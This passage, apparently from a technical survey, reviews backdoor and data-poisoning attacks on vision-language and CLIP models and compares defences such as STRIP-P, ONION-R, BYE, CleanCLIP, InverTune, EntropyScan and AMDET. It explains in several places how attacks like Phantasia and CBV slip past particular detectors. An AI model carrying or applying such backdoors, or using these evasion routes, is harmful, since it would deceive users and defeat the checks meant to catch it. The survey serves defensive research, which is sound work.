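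*CBV* measures how closely each altered image resembles the original, but not how well it fits its caption. Scoring both versions of each image against the same caption would show whether the alteration changes the fit, as measured by a given CLIP model. At the speed Hessel and colleagues reported, scoring both versions of 10,000 images would take about five minutes. Until someone publishes such a comparison, screeners should treat it as possible, but not established, that an agreement check misses CBV.

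*CBV* also reports no experiment in which people tried to find the poisoned images. It supports the claim that people would miss them with example pictures, in which the competing methods leave visible noise and CBV doesn't.

### BYORn and answers that are nearly right

BYORn replaces training answers that a pretrained model finds implausible, so plausible poisoned answers should be the hardest for it to catch. The abstract of *BYORn* says only that poisoned answers are "often" implausible, so some may be plausible. It also reports that the defence remained effective against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around it, but gives no figures for those attacks and doesn't say whether their answers were plausible. An attack can be designed to get around BYORn without using plausible answers, so this result is not evidence that the defence works against plausible poisoned answers.

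The earlier example of two dogs shows the difficulty. Suppose the model gives "Three" a probability of 0.10 as the first word and gives the remaining tokens the same probabilities as in the correct answer.

| Answer | Probability of each token | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| "Two dogs." | 0.60, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.48 |
| "Three dogs." | 0.10, 0.50, 0.80 | 1.07 |
| "A wallet." | 0.02, 0.001, 0.70 | 3.73 |

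"Three dogs." and "A wallet." are equally false, but "Three dogs." scores much closer to the correct answer. A threshold of 2 would flag only "A wallet." A threshold of 1 would flag both, along with many unpoisoned answers that use unusual words or respond to open questions.

A yes-or-no question might work better here because the judging model would have to count the dogs rather than merely rate the wording. It may still accept the false answer if it miscounts, for example when one dog is half hidden behind a sofa.

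Replacing captions would also do little against an attack like CBV, whose captions are accurate. BYORn would be unlikely to replace such a caption, and if it did, the new one would probably describe the same scene. The altered image would therefore stay in the data with much the same text as before.

### STRIP-P: does the answer change with the picture?

Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, first tested whether existing backdoors in vision-language models are as hard to detect as their inventors suggest. They adapted two older defences that examine a model's outputs. STRIP-P, a version of STRIP, works on one image at a time:

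1. Blend the image in equal parts with each of five other images.
2. Ask the model the same question about each blend.
3. Calculate the perplexity of each answer (low for text that is easy to predict).
4. Flag the image if the five perplexities are suspiciously low and steady.

Blending a clean photograph of a street with one of a beach or a kitchen changes the image a great deal, so the model's answers should change too. The choice of second image makes little difference if a trigger controls the output. The supplement to *Phantasia* shows this for AnyDoor, an attack that alters inputs and needs no poisoned training data, with the model answering "This is a bomb" for every blend.

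With invented numbers, the five answers about the street might have perplexities of 45, 130, 60, 210 and 85, while a fixed sentence might have a perplexity of 30 every time. Tran and Nguyen describe the method as measuring how much the perplexity varies, but their published algorithm calculates its average. Both would work in this example, because the perplexities for the street vary and their average, 106, is well above 30. The two versions could give different results when the answers differ but are all equally easy to predict, so anyone who uses STRIP-P has to decide which one to apply.

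STRIP-P separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for both AnyDoor and Shadowcast. The Shadowcast result needs caution because Tran and Nguyen may have tested an adapted version. They list noise as its trigger, whereas ordinary photographs set off the false description in the original attack. The same caution applies to the comparison in *CBV*, where Shadowcast succeeded on 56% to 58% of triggered images in captioning and 63% to 66% in question answering. These figures don't show how well the attack or a defence would do in the original setting.

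STRIP-P could also raise false alarms when a question has few possible answers. If the question is whether a picture was taken outdoors, a model without a backdoor might answer "Yes" for all five blends. The method also takes a fair amount of extra computation, since the model has to generate five extra answers for every input.

### ONION-R: cutting out an inserted phrase

The other defence, ONION-R, examines only the model's output text. Tran and Nguyen found that the original ONION works poorly on inserted phrases of several words, so their version removes words repeatedly.

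For an answer $s$ and its $i$-th word, the suspicion score is

$$F_i=\text{PPL}(s)-\text{PPL}(s_{\setminus i}),$$

where PPL is perplexity and $s_{\setminus i}$ is the answer without that word. A high positive score means that the sentence becomes much easier to predict once the word is gone. ONION-R removes the word with the highest score and then recalculates everything. It stops when the perplexity is 100 or less, or when the scores are all positive or all negative, which Tran and Nguyen consider typical of clean sentences. Finally, it deletes everything between the outermost words it has removed.

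One example is a caption about an older woman under an umbrella, with the phrase "bad model with backdoor injected" in the middle. Suppose the caption has a perplexity of 400. Removing "backdoor" might lower it to 260, removing "injected" to 170, and removing "bad" to 95. ONION-R then stops and deletes the rest of the phrase, including "model" and "with", which might not have looked odd on their own.

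This worked very well on two attacks that insert a fixed phrase.

| Attack | Success rate without ONION-R | Success rate with ONION-R |
|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| VLOOD | 93.2% | 2.9% |

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* reports that both attacks were designed to keep the rest of the output faithful to the image. This helps the defender, because the text left after the deletion should still be a good caption.

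ONION-R cleans the output but leaves the backdoor in the model. Tran and Nguyen don't report how often it damages unpoisoned answers. If a long answer contained an unusual name near the beginning and another near the end, and ONION-R removed both, its final step would delete everything between them. A defender could avoid this by using ONION-R only to flag answers and keeping the original text for review.

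### Phantasia: answers to a hidden question

Tran and Nguyen then designed Phantasia to avoid the weaknesses they had found. When the trigger is present, a model with this backdoor answers a question chosen by the attacker instead of the one the user asked. The answer still depends on the picture, so the model doesn't repeat a fixed phrase, and the answer contains no strange phrase for ONION-R to remove.

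ONION-R removed nothing from Phantasia's answers, and the success rates were unchanged at 20.42% for captions and 55.18% for questions. The results table labels the second figure as OKVQA, but it matches the main result for the VQAv2 dataset. This is probably a labelling mistake and doesn't affect the conclusion.

The 20.42% figure also understates the attack's success, because it measures how similar the model's text is to a reference answer. For captions, the hidden request was for an advertising slogan, and many slogans could suit the same picture. On another measure, of whether the output does what the attacker wanted, Phantasia scored 100% with the trigger and 0% without it.

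STRIP-P reliably detected Phantasia when the type of answer didn't suit the task, such as a two-word answer where the user expected a full caption, but it failed when the answer had the expected form. Perplexity depends partly on the length and style of a text, so STRIP-P may have been detecting the unusual form of the answers. If so, a defender could check the form directly, without blending any images.

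Tran and Nguyen also claim that Phantasia evades defences based on attention. In their example, the model attended to the surfboard and waves, not the trigger, when it wrote about surfing. They didn't run an attention-based defence, so this claim is an inference as well.

### Fitting the picture without answering the question

Tran and Nguyen describe Phantasia's answers as plausible. Their examples mostly fit the picture, but many plainly don't answer the user.

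| User's request | Model's answer with the trigger | Does it fit the picture? | Does it answer the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the image | "Ride the snow feel the thrill" | Yes | No, it is a slogan |
| What city is this? | A colour | Yes, if the colour is prominent | No |
| What breed is this cat? | A colour | Yes, if the colour is prominent | No |
| Which object is closest to the car? | The second-closest object | Yes | It seems to, but is false |

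Someone who asked for a city's name and got a colour would know something had gone wrong, though they might blame an ordinary error. A judging model given both the question and the answer should detect the mismatch too. Neither STRIP-P nor ONION-R compares the two. ONION-R doesn't use the question or the image, and STRIP-P measures only how the perplexity changes with blending. Phantasia's success against them therefore doesn't show that it would evade a check like VDC or BYORn's likelihood score.

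The last row is the most worrying because the answer has the right form and names an object that is in the picture. To find the error, a judge would have to work out which object is closer. Tran and Nguyen use this case to illustrate the danger, but their experiments didn't include it. Their closest test used hidden questions on other subjects, such as the season or the largest object in the picture.

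In Phantasia, unlike CBV, a malicious provider gives away a finished model, so victims would not find the backdoor by screening their own data. They can still run STRIP-P or ONION-R on the model's outputs, or use an unrelated model to check whether each answer addresses the question.

### Which findings come from direct tests

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| CBV withstands fine-pruning, TIJO, STRIP and Neural Cleanse | Tested, though the use of Neural Cleanse is unclear |
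| CBV gets past agreement checks | Inferred from its unchanged captions |
| BYORn withstands attacks designed against it | Tested, but the abstract doesn't specify whether the answers were plausible |
| STRIP-P detects AnyDoor and Shadowcast | Tested, possibly on an adapted Shadowcast |
| ONION-R removes the phrases of TrojVLM and VLOOD | Tested |
| Phantasia gets past ONION-R | Tested |
| Phantasia gets past STRIP-P | Tested, and true only when the answer has the expected form |
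| Phantasia gets past attention-based defences | Inferred from attention maps |

Neither *CBV* nor *Phantasia* gives a true positive rate for an agreement check, so we can't use them to estimate how many plausible poisoned answers such a check would miss. The closest measurement is Liang and colleagues' test of VDC on BadCLIP++, in which VDC caught 58.21% of the poisoned pairs. However, the false part of those captions named an object that wasn't in the picture. An answer that names a real object but gets its position or number wrong could be harder to catch.

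## Checks that do not depend on mismatch

A trigger can leave traces unrelated to the text. It may change where a model places an image among other images, which part of the image the model attends to, or how the model responds to changes in the input. Defences look for these traces in the training data, the trained model, or its inputs. Each defence relies on an assumption other than mismatched text, and some fail on the same attacks that get past checks for mismatched pairs.

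### Images with few close neighbours

Huang and colleagues look at where a CLIP model trained on the suspect data places each image in its embedding space. They find that poisoned images have much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones. A beach photograph usually has many others close by, but one with a trigger lies away from them and has few close neighbours, because few other images in the dataset carry the trigger.

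One of their detectors, DAO (dimensionality-aware outlier detection), measures the distance $d_k(x)$ from an image $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. It then compares this with the same distance for each of the $k$ neighbours:

$$\text{DAO}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\left(\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}(o)}.$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of neighbours. The exponent, local intrinsic dimensionality, describes how quickly the number of images grows as one moves outwards from $o$. It would be about 2 for points spread over a flat surface and 3 for points filling a room. A score near 1 means that $x$ has surroundings about as crowded as its neighbours do, and a high score is suspicious. Two invented images show the calculation for $k=2$, with exponents of 3 and 2:

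| Image | Distance to second neighbour | Same distance for its two neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, clean | 0.42 | 0.40 and 0.45 | 1.01 |
| Deer with a patch | 0.80 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 5.28 |

DAO needs a model that has learned from the poisoned data, whereas similarity scoring works best with a clean one. In a clean model, the patch would move the deer image's embedding only a little, and its neighbourhood would look normal.

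The choice of $k$ matters because a backdoored model places images with the same trigger close together. If the comparison set contains more than $k$ of them, the $k$ nearest neighbours of each can all be poisoned too, and all of these images can score about 1. Comparing each image with a random sample reduces this risk. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a sample of 2,000 images contains about 10 poisoned ones, so the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image must include some clean ones. Huang and colleagues report that the method can clean a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four data-centre graphics cards.

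In the tests by Chen and colleagues, DAO had an average AUROC of 0.9294 over nine attacks but only 0.8274 on the label-consistent attack, a little better than similarity scoring and well below CASCADE. The comparison is weak evidence because some of the paper's figures for DAO contradict each other. The drop is still plausible. DAO ignores captions, but an image of a banana with a trigger and a caption about bananas may stay close to ordinary banana images, because the model associates both the fruit and the trigger with the same words.

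### Predictions that survive interference

PSBD (prediction shift backdoor detection) comes from work on image classifiers. It switches off random parts of a trained network (dropout) and compares the predictions with those of the intact network. For a clean photograph of a deer, the probability of "deer" might fall from 0.80 to 0.45. For an image with a trigger, the probability of the attacker's target class might fall only from 0.99 to 0.97, because the backdoor dominates the prediction. PSBD flags training images whose predictions barely change, and it needs a small set of clean images to decide how little change is suspicious.

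A method that never looks at the caption can do far worse than one that depends on mismatch, even against an attack whose captions partly fit their images. When Liang and colleagues tried PSBD on BadCLIP++, it caught 0.3% of the poisoned samples, or about 5 out of 1,500. VDC, which depends on mismatch, caught 58.21%.

### Believe Your Eyes: where the model looks

*Backdoor Cleaning Without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-Tuning* presents Believe Your Eyes (BYE), a method that screens data for vision-language models. BYE assumes that a trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the picture.

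BYE first fine-tunes the model on the whole suspect dataset, including any poison. It then runs each training example through the model and records how much attention the first token of the answer pays to each part of the image. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 parts. If $a_t$ is the share of attention on part $t$, the entropy in one layer of the network is

$$H=-\sum_{t=1}^{576}a_t\log a_t.$$

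Entropy is highest, at 6.36, when attention is spread evenly over the whole image. It falls to 2.21 if four parts under a patch share 90% of the attention and the rest share the other 10%.

Not every layer shows the difference, so BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies in each layer and measures how far apart they are:

$$\text{separation}=\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}.$$

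BYE keeps layers with a separation of at least 2. For example, a layer whose curves have means of 4.9 and 3.3 and spreads of 0.4 and 0.5 scores 2.5, so it is kept. BYE averages each example's entropy over these layers, splits the examples into two groups with another pair of curves, and deletes the group with the lower entropy. It then fine-tunes the model again on the remaining examples. The defender needs no clean data but does need access to the model's internal attention and enough computing power to fine-tune twice.

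The experiments used three question-answering datasets and one captioning dataset. In each, 10% of the training images had a small black square in the centre and were paired with the same reply.

| Dataset | Poison caught, LLaVA-1.5 | Attack success before and after, LLaVA-1.5 | Poison caught, InternVL2.5 | Attack success before and after, InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 94.69% | 97.32%, 0.05% | 97.91% | 97.12%, 8.97% |
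| IconQA | 86.40% | 87.85%, 0.00% | 91.00% | 92.13%, 6.87% |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 80.30% | 82.80%, 1.40% | 82.00% | 76.60%, 12.40% |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.40% | 99.90%, 0.00% | 99.80% | 99.76%, 7.18% |

At least 92% of the examples BYE deleted were poisoned, so it removed little clean data. Deleting a random fifth of ScienceQA instead left the attack on LLaVA-1.5 with a 97.12% success rate.

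On Flickr30k, BYE left about 197 of 1,000 poisoned examples in LLaVA-1.5's data, yet the attack almost disappeared. This fits *BackdoorVLM*, where about 200 poisoned examples with a small patch were too few to backdoor the same model. On RSVQA, BYE left only 2 of 1,000 in InternVL2.5's data, yet the attack still worked 7.18% of the time. The BYE paper doesn't explain this rate, though a model that never saw the poison should hardly ever give the attacker's reply.

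BYE also caught most poisoned examples when the patch varied in position, had a checkerboard texture or appeared several times in one image. In the last two cases, about a fifth of the examples it deleted were clean.

All these triggers are patches, and none of the poisoned replies matched its image. BYE doesn't use the reply, so a plausible reply would not directly hide a patch from it. A trigger that spreads over the image would be harder to detect. *BackdoorVLM*'s attention maps show attention spreading over an image with a blended trigger, which would not produce the low entropy that BYE relies on. CBV changes the most meaningful parts of an image, and a model that attends to those parts may look normal. At lower poisoning rates, there may be too few poisoned examples to form a second curve. A clean example can also have low entropy, for instance when the question is about one small road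 sign.

### CleanCLIP: further training on clean pairs

A defender who already has a backdoored model can try to repair it without finding the poisoned data. CleanCLIP does this. Despite its name, it is a method of fine-tuning and doesn't filter anything. Bansal and colleagues continue training the model on pairs that they know to be clean, with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{self}}.$$

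The first term is the usual CLIP loss. The second pulls each image towards a randomly altered copy of itself and away from other images, and does the same for captions. The backdoor links something in the image to words in a caption. Because the second term never compares an image with a caption, training on it does nothing to preserve that link.

Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs. The table shows attack success rates and, in the last column, clean accuracy on ImageNet.

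| Loss used in fine-tuning | Patch | Blended picture | Warp | Label-consistent | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% | 18.3–19.3% |
| CLIP loss alone | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% | 17.8–18.5% |
| Self-supervised loss alone | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11.1–13.4% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% | 18.1–19.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data therefore did very little to remove the backdoor. The second loss removed it but damaged the match between images and captions, which the first loss preserved.

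The label-consistent column is the most useful here because the poisoned images kept their own captions about bananas. Bansal and colleagues tried a version of Anti-Backdoor Learning, which searches for poisoned pairs during training and makes the model unlearn them. It found 64.66% of the poisoned pairs in the patch attack but only 3 of the 1,500 in the label-consistent attack, and they attribute the misses to the matching captions. CleanCLIP cut the success rate of the label-consistent attack from 83.58% to 11.08% because it didn't have to find the poisoned pairs.

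Poisoned pairs whose images and captions match can even be easier to stop. When Bansal and colleagues trained on the poisoned data with both losses from the start, the label-consistent attack worked only 0.01% of the time, but the other three attacks still worked 88% to 99% of the time.

CleanCLIP needs a lot of clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 53.00% of the time and the label-consistent attack 27.52%. The source of the pairs also matters. The patch worked 29.31% of the time after fine-tuning on COCO and 2.5% after fine-tuning on another caption collection. Clean accuracy fell to about 15% with both datasets.

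The method also seems weaker on better models. Bansal and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in a CLIP model pretrained on 400 million pairs, and fine-tuning on 250,000 clean pairs reduced its success rate from 94.6% to 17%. In later tests of the method, BadCLIP still succeeded 75% to 90% of the time. A defender with labelled images can instead fine-tune the image encoder as an ordinary classifier. Doing this with 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs cut the success rates of all four attacks in the table to 0.17% or less, but it produces a classifier for the labelled classes rather than a general image-text model.

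### InverTune: finding the backdoor before removing it

General fine-tuning adjusts the whole model because the defender doesn't know where the backdoor is. *InverTune*, a paper by Sun, Li and colleagues from a security conference in February 2026, describes a repair method that first works out what the backdoor does. The defender needs the CLIP model's weights and some clean images, but no poisoned data.

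The first step finds the target class. Sun and colleagues compute a single disturbance that makes the model misclassify almost any image it is added to. In a clean model, the misclassified images don't consistently fall into any one class. In a backdoored model, many of them fall into the target class, because the easiest way to cause errors is to exploit the weakness that the backdoor created. InverTune therefore picks the class whose share of predictions rises most. When the BadCLIP attack used "mushroom" as its target, the disturbance raised the number of images classified as mushrooms from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000.

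In the second step, InverTune reconstructs a trigger by searching for a change that makes images match the text "mushroom" while altering their appearance and embeddings as little as possible. The result doesn't have to look like the attacker's trigger as long as it has the same effect. The reconstructed triggers activated the six backdoors in the main test 76% to 91% of the time.

The third step uses this trigger for the repair. InverTune compares the model's internal activity with and without it, and selects the neurons that react most. It then fine-tunes only those, with the loss

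$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{activation}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{preserve}}.$$

The first term makes the selected neurons respond to a triggered image as they do to its clean version. The second preserves the similarity between clean images and their texts. Without the second term, clean accuracy fell to 0.12%.

Sun and colleagues planted the backdoors in a pretrained CLIP model using 500,000 pairs, of which 0.3% were poisoned. The table shows attack success rates on ImageNet. Its fourth column gives the lowest rate among four other fine-tuning defences, including CleanCLIP.

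| Attack | No defence | CleanCLIP | Best of the other defences | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 87.73% | 4.62% | 3.87% | 0.02% |
| Blended picture | 96.35% | 52.36% | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| Periodic signal | 82.57% | 36.72% | 9.89% | 0.28% |
| Warp | 96.18% | 24.98% | 4.51% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 80.13% | 5.21% | 0.19% | 1.02% |
| BadCLIP | 98.36% | 75.17% | 17.78% | 0.49% |

For BadCLIP, clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. InverTune used 50,000 clean images, a tenth as many as the other defences used, and took about two hours on one consumer graphics card. It reduced a clean model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a defender loses little by applying it to a model that turns out to be harmless.

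The repair depends heavily on finding the right target. When Sun and colleagues gave InverTune the closely related class "agaric" instead of the true target, BadCLIP's success rate still fell to 0.97%, but with "bee" it stayed at 78.88%. The search covers ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sun and colleagues argue that a related class will usually work in place of a target outside the list. The agaric result supports this for targets that are objects, but it is little evidence for targets such as company names or slogans.

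The first step can also miss a weak backdoor. With about 50 poisoned pairs, InverTune couldn't identify BadCLIP's target, but the attack worked only 1.30% of the time, so there was little to remove. With five times as many pairs, the attack worked 65.53% of the time, and InverTune reduced that to 0.05%. InverTune needed two rounds to repair a model with four backdoors. After the first round, three still worked more than 20% of the time, so a defender should repeat the search after a repair.

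None of these tests included poisoned pairs whose captions matched their images. For the attacks that used text, Sun and colleagues gave randomly chosen images captions about mushrooms. InverTune doesn't use the training pairs, so true captions can't directly interfere with it, but nobody has measured whether backdoors learned from true captions leave the same weakness in the model.

### EntropyScan: is this model backdoored?

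*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks a downloaded vision-language model for a backdoor by examining its attention to ordinary images. The method assumes that planting a backdoor slightly changes the model's attention even when the trigger is absent, whereas BYE relies on unusual attention when the trigger is present. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger, but needs the model's weights, 200 clean images and a trusted model of the same design, normally the developer's official version.

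EntropyScan uses the first layer of the language model, where image and text first come together. It takes the attention on the image, rescales it so that the shares $p_j$ add up to 1, and calculates

$$H=1-\sum_j p_j^2.$$

With four image parts, equal attention gives an entropy of 0.75, while attention shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.48. The suspect model's entropy is compared with the trusted model's average and normal spread on the same images. If the average is 0.90 and the spread is 0.02, an entropy of 0.95 in the suspect model is 2.5 spreads above the average.

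Each image gets a score for how far it lies from the trusted model's typical value. EntropyScan uses AUROC to measure how well these scores separate the two models. A value of 0.5 means that the two models' attention looks the same. EntropyScan reports a backdoor if the value is 0.8 or above.

Ge and colleagues tested 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones fine-tuned the same way on clean data. EntropyScan flagged none of the clean models and all the models backdoored with ImgTrojan or VL-Trojan. Among the Shadowcast models, it flagged 87.5% of those made to call something by the wrong name and 93.8% of those made to describe something misleadingly. An older method that clusters a model's internal activity found 9.4% of the first Shadowcast group and none of the second.

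(The paper's F1 scores, which should combine the share of backdoored models found with the share of alarms that were right, are really accuracies. It lists an F1 of 0.5 for the method that found no Shadowcast models, where the correct value is 0.)

Shadowcast's poisoned text matches what a person sees in the image, so this result is direct evidence on consistent poisons, which few of the other methods have. The result depends on the attack's strength. At poisoning rates of 0.14% and 0.28%, the attacks worked about 16% and 22% of the time, and the average AUROC was 0.766 and 0.773, below the threshold. At rates of 0.57% and above, the average was above 0.8.

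Ge and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to keep its first-layer attention looking normal. This lowered the average AUROC from 0.906 to 0.813 and the attack's success rate from 80.9% to 70.3%. They take this as a sign that the defence is resilient, but an average of 0.813 is barely above the threshold, so some of these models may well have passed as clean.

The absence of false alarms also calls for caution, because each clean model had the same training settings as a backdoored one and a clean dataset of the same kind. A hospital's model fine-tuned on X-rays could differ much more from the official version without having a backdoor. A defender could check this by fine-tuning the official model on trusted X-rays and seeing whether EntropyScan flags the result. The scan takes about four seconds on four older data-centre GPUs, but it doesn't identify the trigger or the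 target, or repair the model.

### AMDET: trigger words in text encoders

EntropyScan and most other model checks concern images. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for trigger words in the text encoders of models such as CLIP. (This is not the Wang group that wrote *MTAttack*.) Testing every possible trigger is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences.

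The AMDET method relies on an effect called feature assimilation. In an ordinary caption, the token embeddings differ from one another. When the caption contains a trigger, the other tokens attend mostly to it and their embeddings become very similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. AMDET adds an artificial token to 4,000 ordinary prompts and adjusts the token's embedding until it produces this effect. The embedding doesn't have to correspond to a real word, so AMDET can change it gradually instead of testing words.

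The search also favours an embedding that moves the output far from both the original prompt and what a trusted earlier version of the model would give. AMDET reports a backdoor if the artificial token produces the effect on nearly all test prompts and the solution passes one more test, which clean models made necessary.

Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's official CLIP also has embeddings that behave like a trigger. When they used one in a prompt for an image generator, the generator produced almost the same picture whatever else the prompt contained. These embeddings resemble the natural weaknesses that Tao and colleagues found in ordinary classifiers. To separate them from planted backdoors, AMDET changes the embedding slightly in many directions and observes how the search's loss changes. The loss rises smoothly on all sides of a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural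 weakness.

In tests on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders, AMDET found 88.89% of the backdoored ones on average, taking about five and a half minutes per encoder. For CLIP, about 87% of its alarms were correct in a test where half the models had a backdoor. It flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP models, calculated from the published figures. If only one in a hundred downloaded models were backdoored, about 6% of the alarms would be correct, so an alarm is a reason to inspect a model more closely rather than proof of a backdoor. For SigLIP, a similar model, AMDET raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors.

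AMDET cannot find image triggers, and Wang and colleagues limit it to fixed triggers that always lead to the same target. The tests do not cover consistent poisons, because in the attacks tested, a trigger in the text overrides the rest of the text.

### Checking inputs while the model is in use

A user who can't inspect the weights can only examine each input as it arrives. STRIP-P does this for vision-language models by blending images. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) keeps the image fixed and varies the text, using only the embeddings that a CLIP service returns.

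For every class the model might predict, GPT-4 writes several accurate descriptions of its shape, colour or behaviour. It also writes an unrelated sentence, which goes after the class name, as in a caption that mentions a goldfish and then a busy city street. For an image embedding $v$, the score is

$$\Omega=\sum_{j}\left[\cos(v,g_j)-\cos(v,r_j)\right],$$

where $g_j$ is the average embedding of the accurate descriptions of class $j$ and $r_j$ is the embedding of the caption with the unrelated sentence. BDetCLIP flags images with low scores. A clean image usually responds to the change in the text. A trigger pulls the image towards the target but carries little information about shapes or colours, so changing the descriptions makes less difference.

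Take a model with only three classes and invented similarities:

| Image | Goldfish, accurate and unrelated | Deer | Banana | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean goldfish | 0.31, 0.24 | 0.17, 0.14 | 0.15, 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Goldfish with a trigger for "banana" | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.29, 0.28 | 0.02 |

The triggered image is very similar to both banana texts, and its two similarity scores differ only slightly. The text embeddings are the same for every image, so the defender computes them once. Each new input then needs only one image embedding and some simple arithmetic. Niu and colleagues report that BDetCLIP was more accurate and faster than earlier detectors.

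The explanation assumes that the trigger is a pattern with little meaning. An everyday object such as a red balloon has a shape and colour that descriptions can match, so it might behave more like clean content. BDetCLIP also needs a list of classes, so it suits image classification better than open-ended search. The check does not use training captions, so a consistent poison would matter only if it taught the model to respond to the trigger differently.

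Another approach is to clean every input without deciding whether it is suspicious. The BYE paper compares its method with one of these, ZIP, which removes noise from each image and reconstructs it. On ScienceQA, ZIP lowered the attack's success on LLaVA-1.5 from 97.32% to 66.48% and ordinary accuracy from 91.72% to 79.97%. It worked much better on satellite images, where the attack's success fell from 99.90% to 5.78%, but accuracy still dropped by more than nine points. Because ZIP changes every image, it reduces accuracy for ordinary users even when the model has no backdoor.

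### Assumptions and evidence

| Method | Stage | What it assumes | What the defender needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAO | Training data | Poisoned images have sparse neighbourhoods | A CLIP model trained on the suspect data | AUROC of 0.8274 on the label-consistent attack |
| PSBD | Training data | Predictions for triggered images survive dropout | A trained model and a few clean images | Caught 0.3% of BadCLIP++ samples |
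| BYE | Fine-tuning data | The trigger concentrates attention | Access to attention, and two rounds of fine-tuning | Caught 80% to 99.8% of samples with a black square; no consistent poisons tested |
| CleanCLIP | Trained model | Separate learning about images and text weakens the backdoor | Weights and about 100,000 clean pairs | Cut the label-consistent attack from 83.58% to 11.08%; left BadCLIP at 75.17% |
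| InverTune | Trained model | Misleading the model in general reveals the target | Weights, 50,000 clean images and a list of possible targets | Cut BadCLIP from 98.36% to 0.49%; no consistent poisons tested |
| EntropyScan | Trained model | A backdoor changes attention to clean images | Weights, a trusted model of the same design and 200 clean images | Found 87.5% and 93.8% of models with two kinds of Shadowcast attack, a consistent poison |
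| AMDET | Trained text encoder | A trigger makes the embeddings of all tokens similar | Weights, a trusted earlier version and 4,000 prompts | Found 88.89% of encoders with text triggers; does not cover image triggers |
| BDetCLIP | Inputs in use | Triggered images respond little to changes in the text | Embeddings, a list of classes and written descriptions | More accurate than earlier detectors, according to Niu and colleagues |
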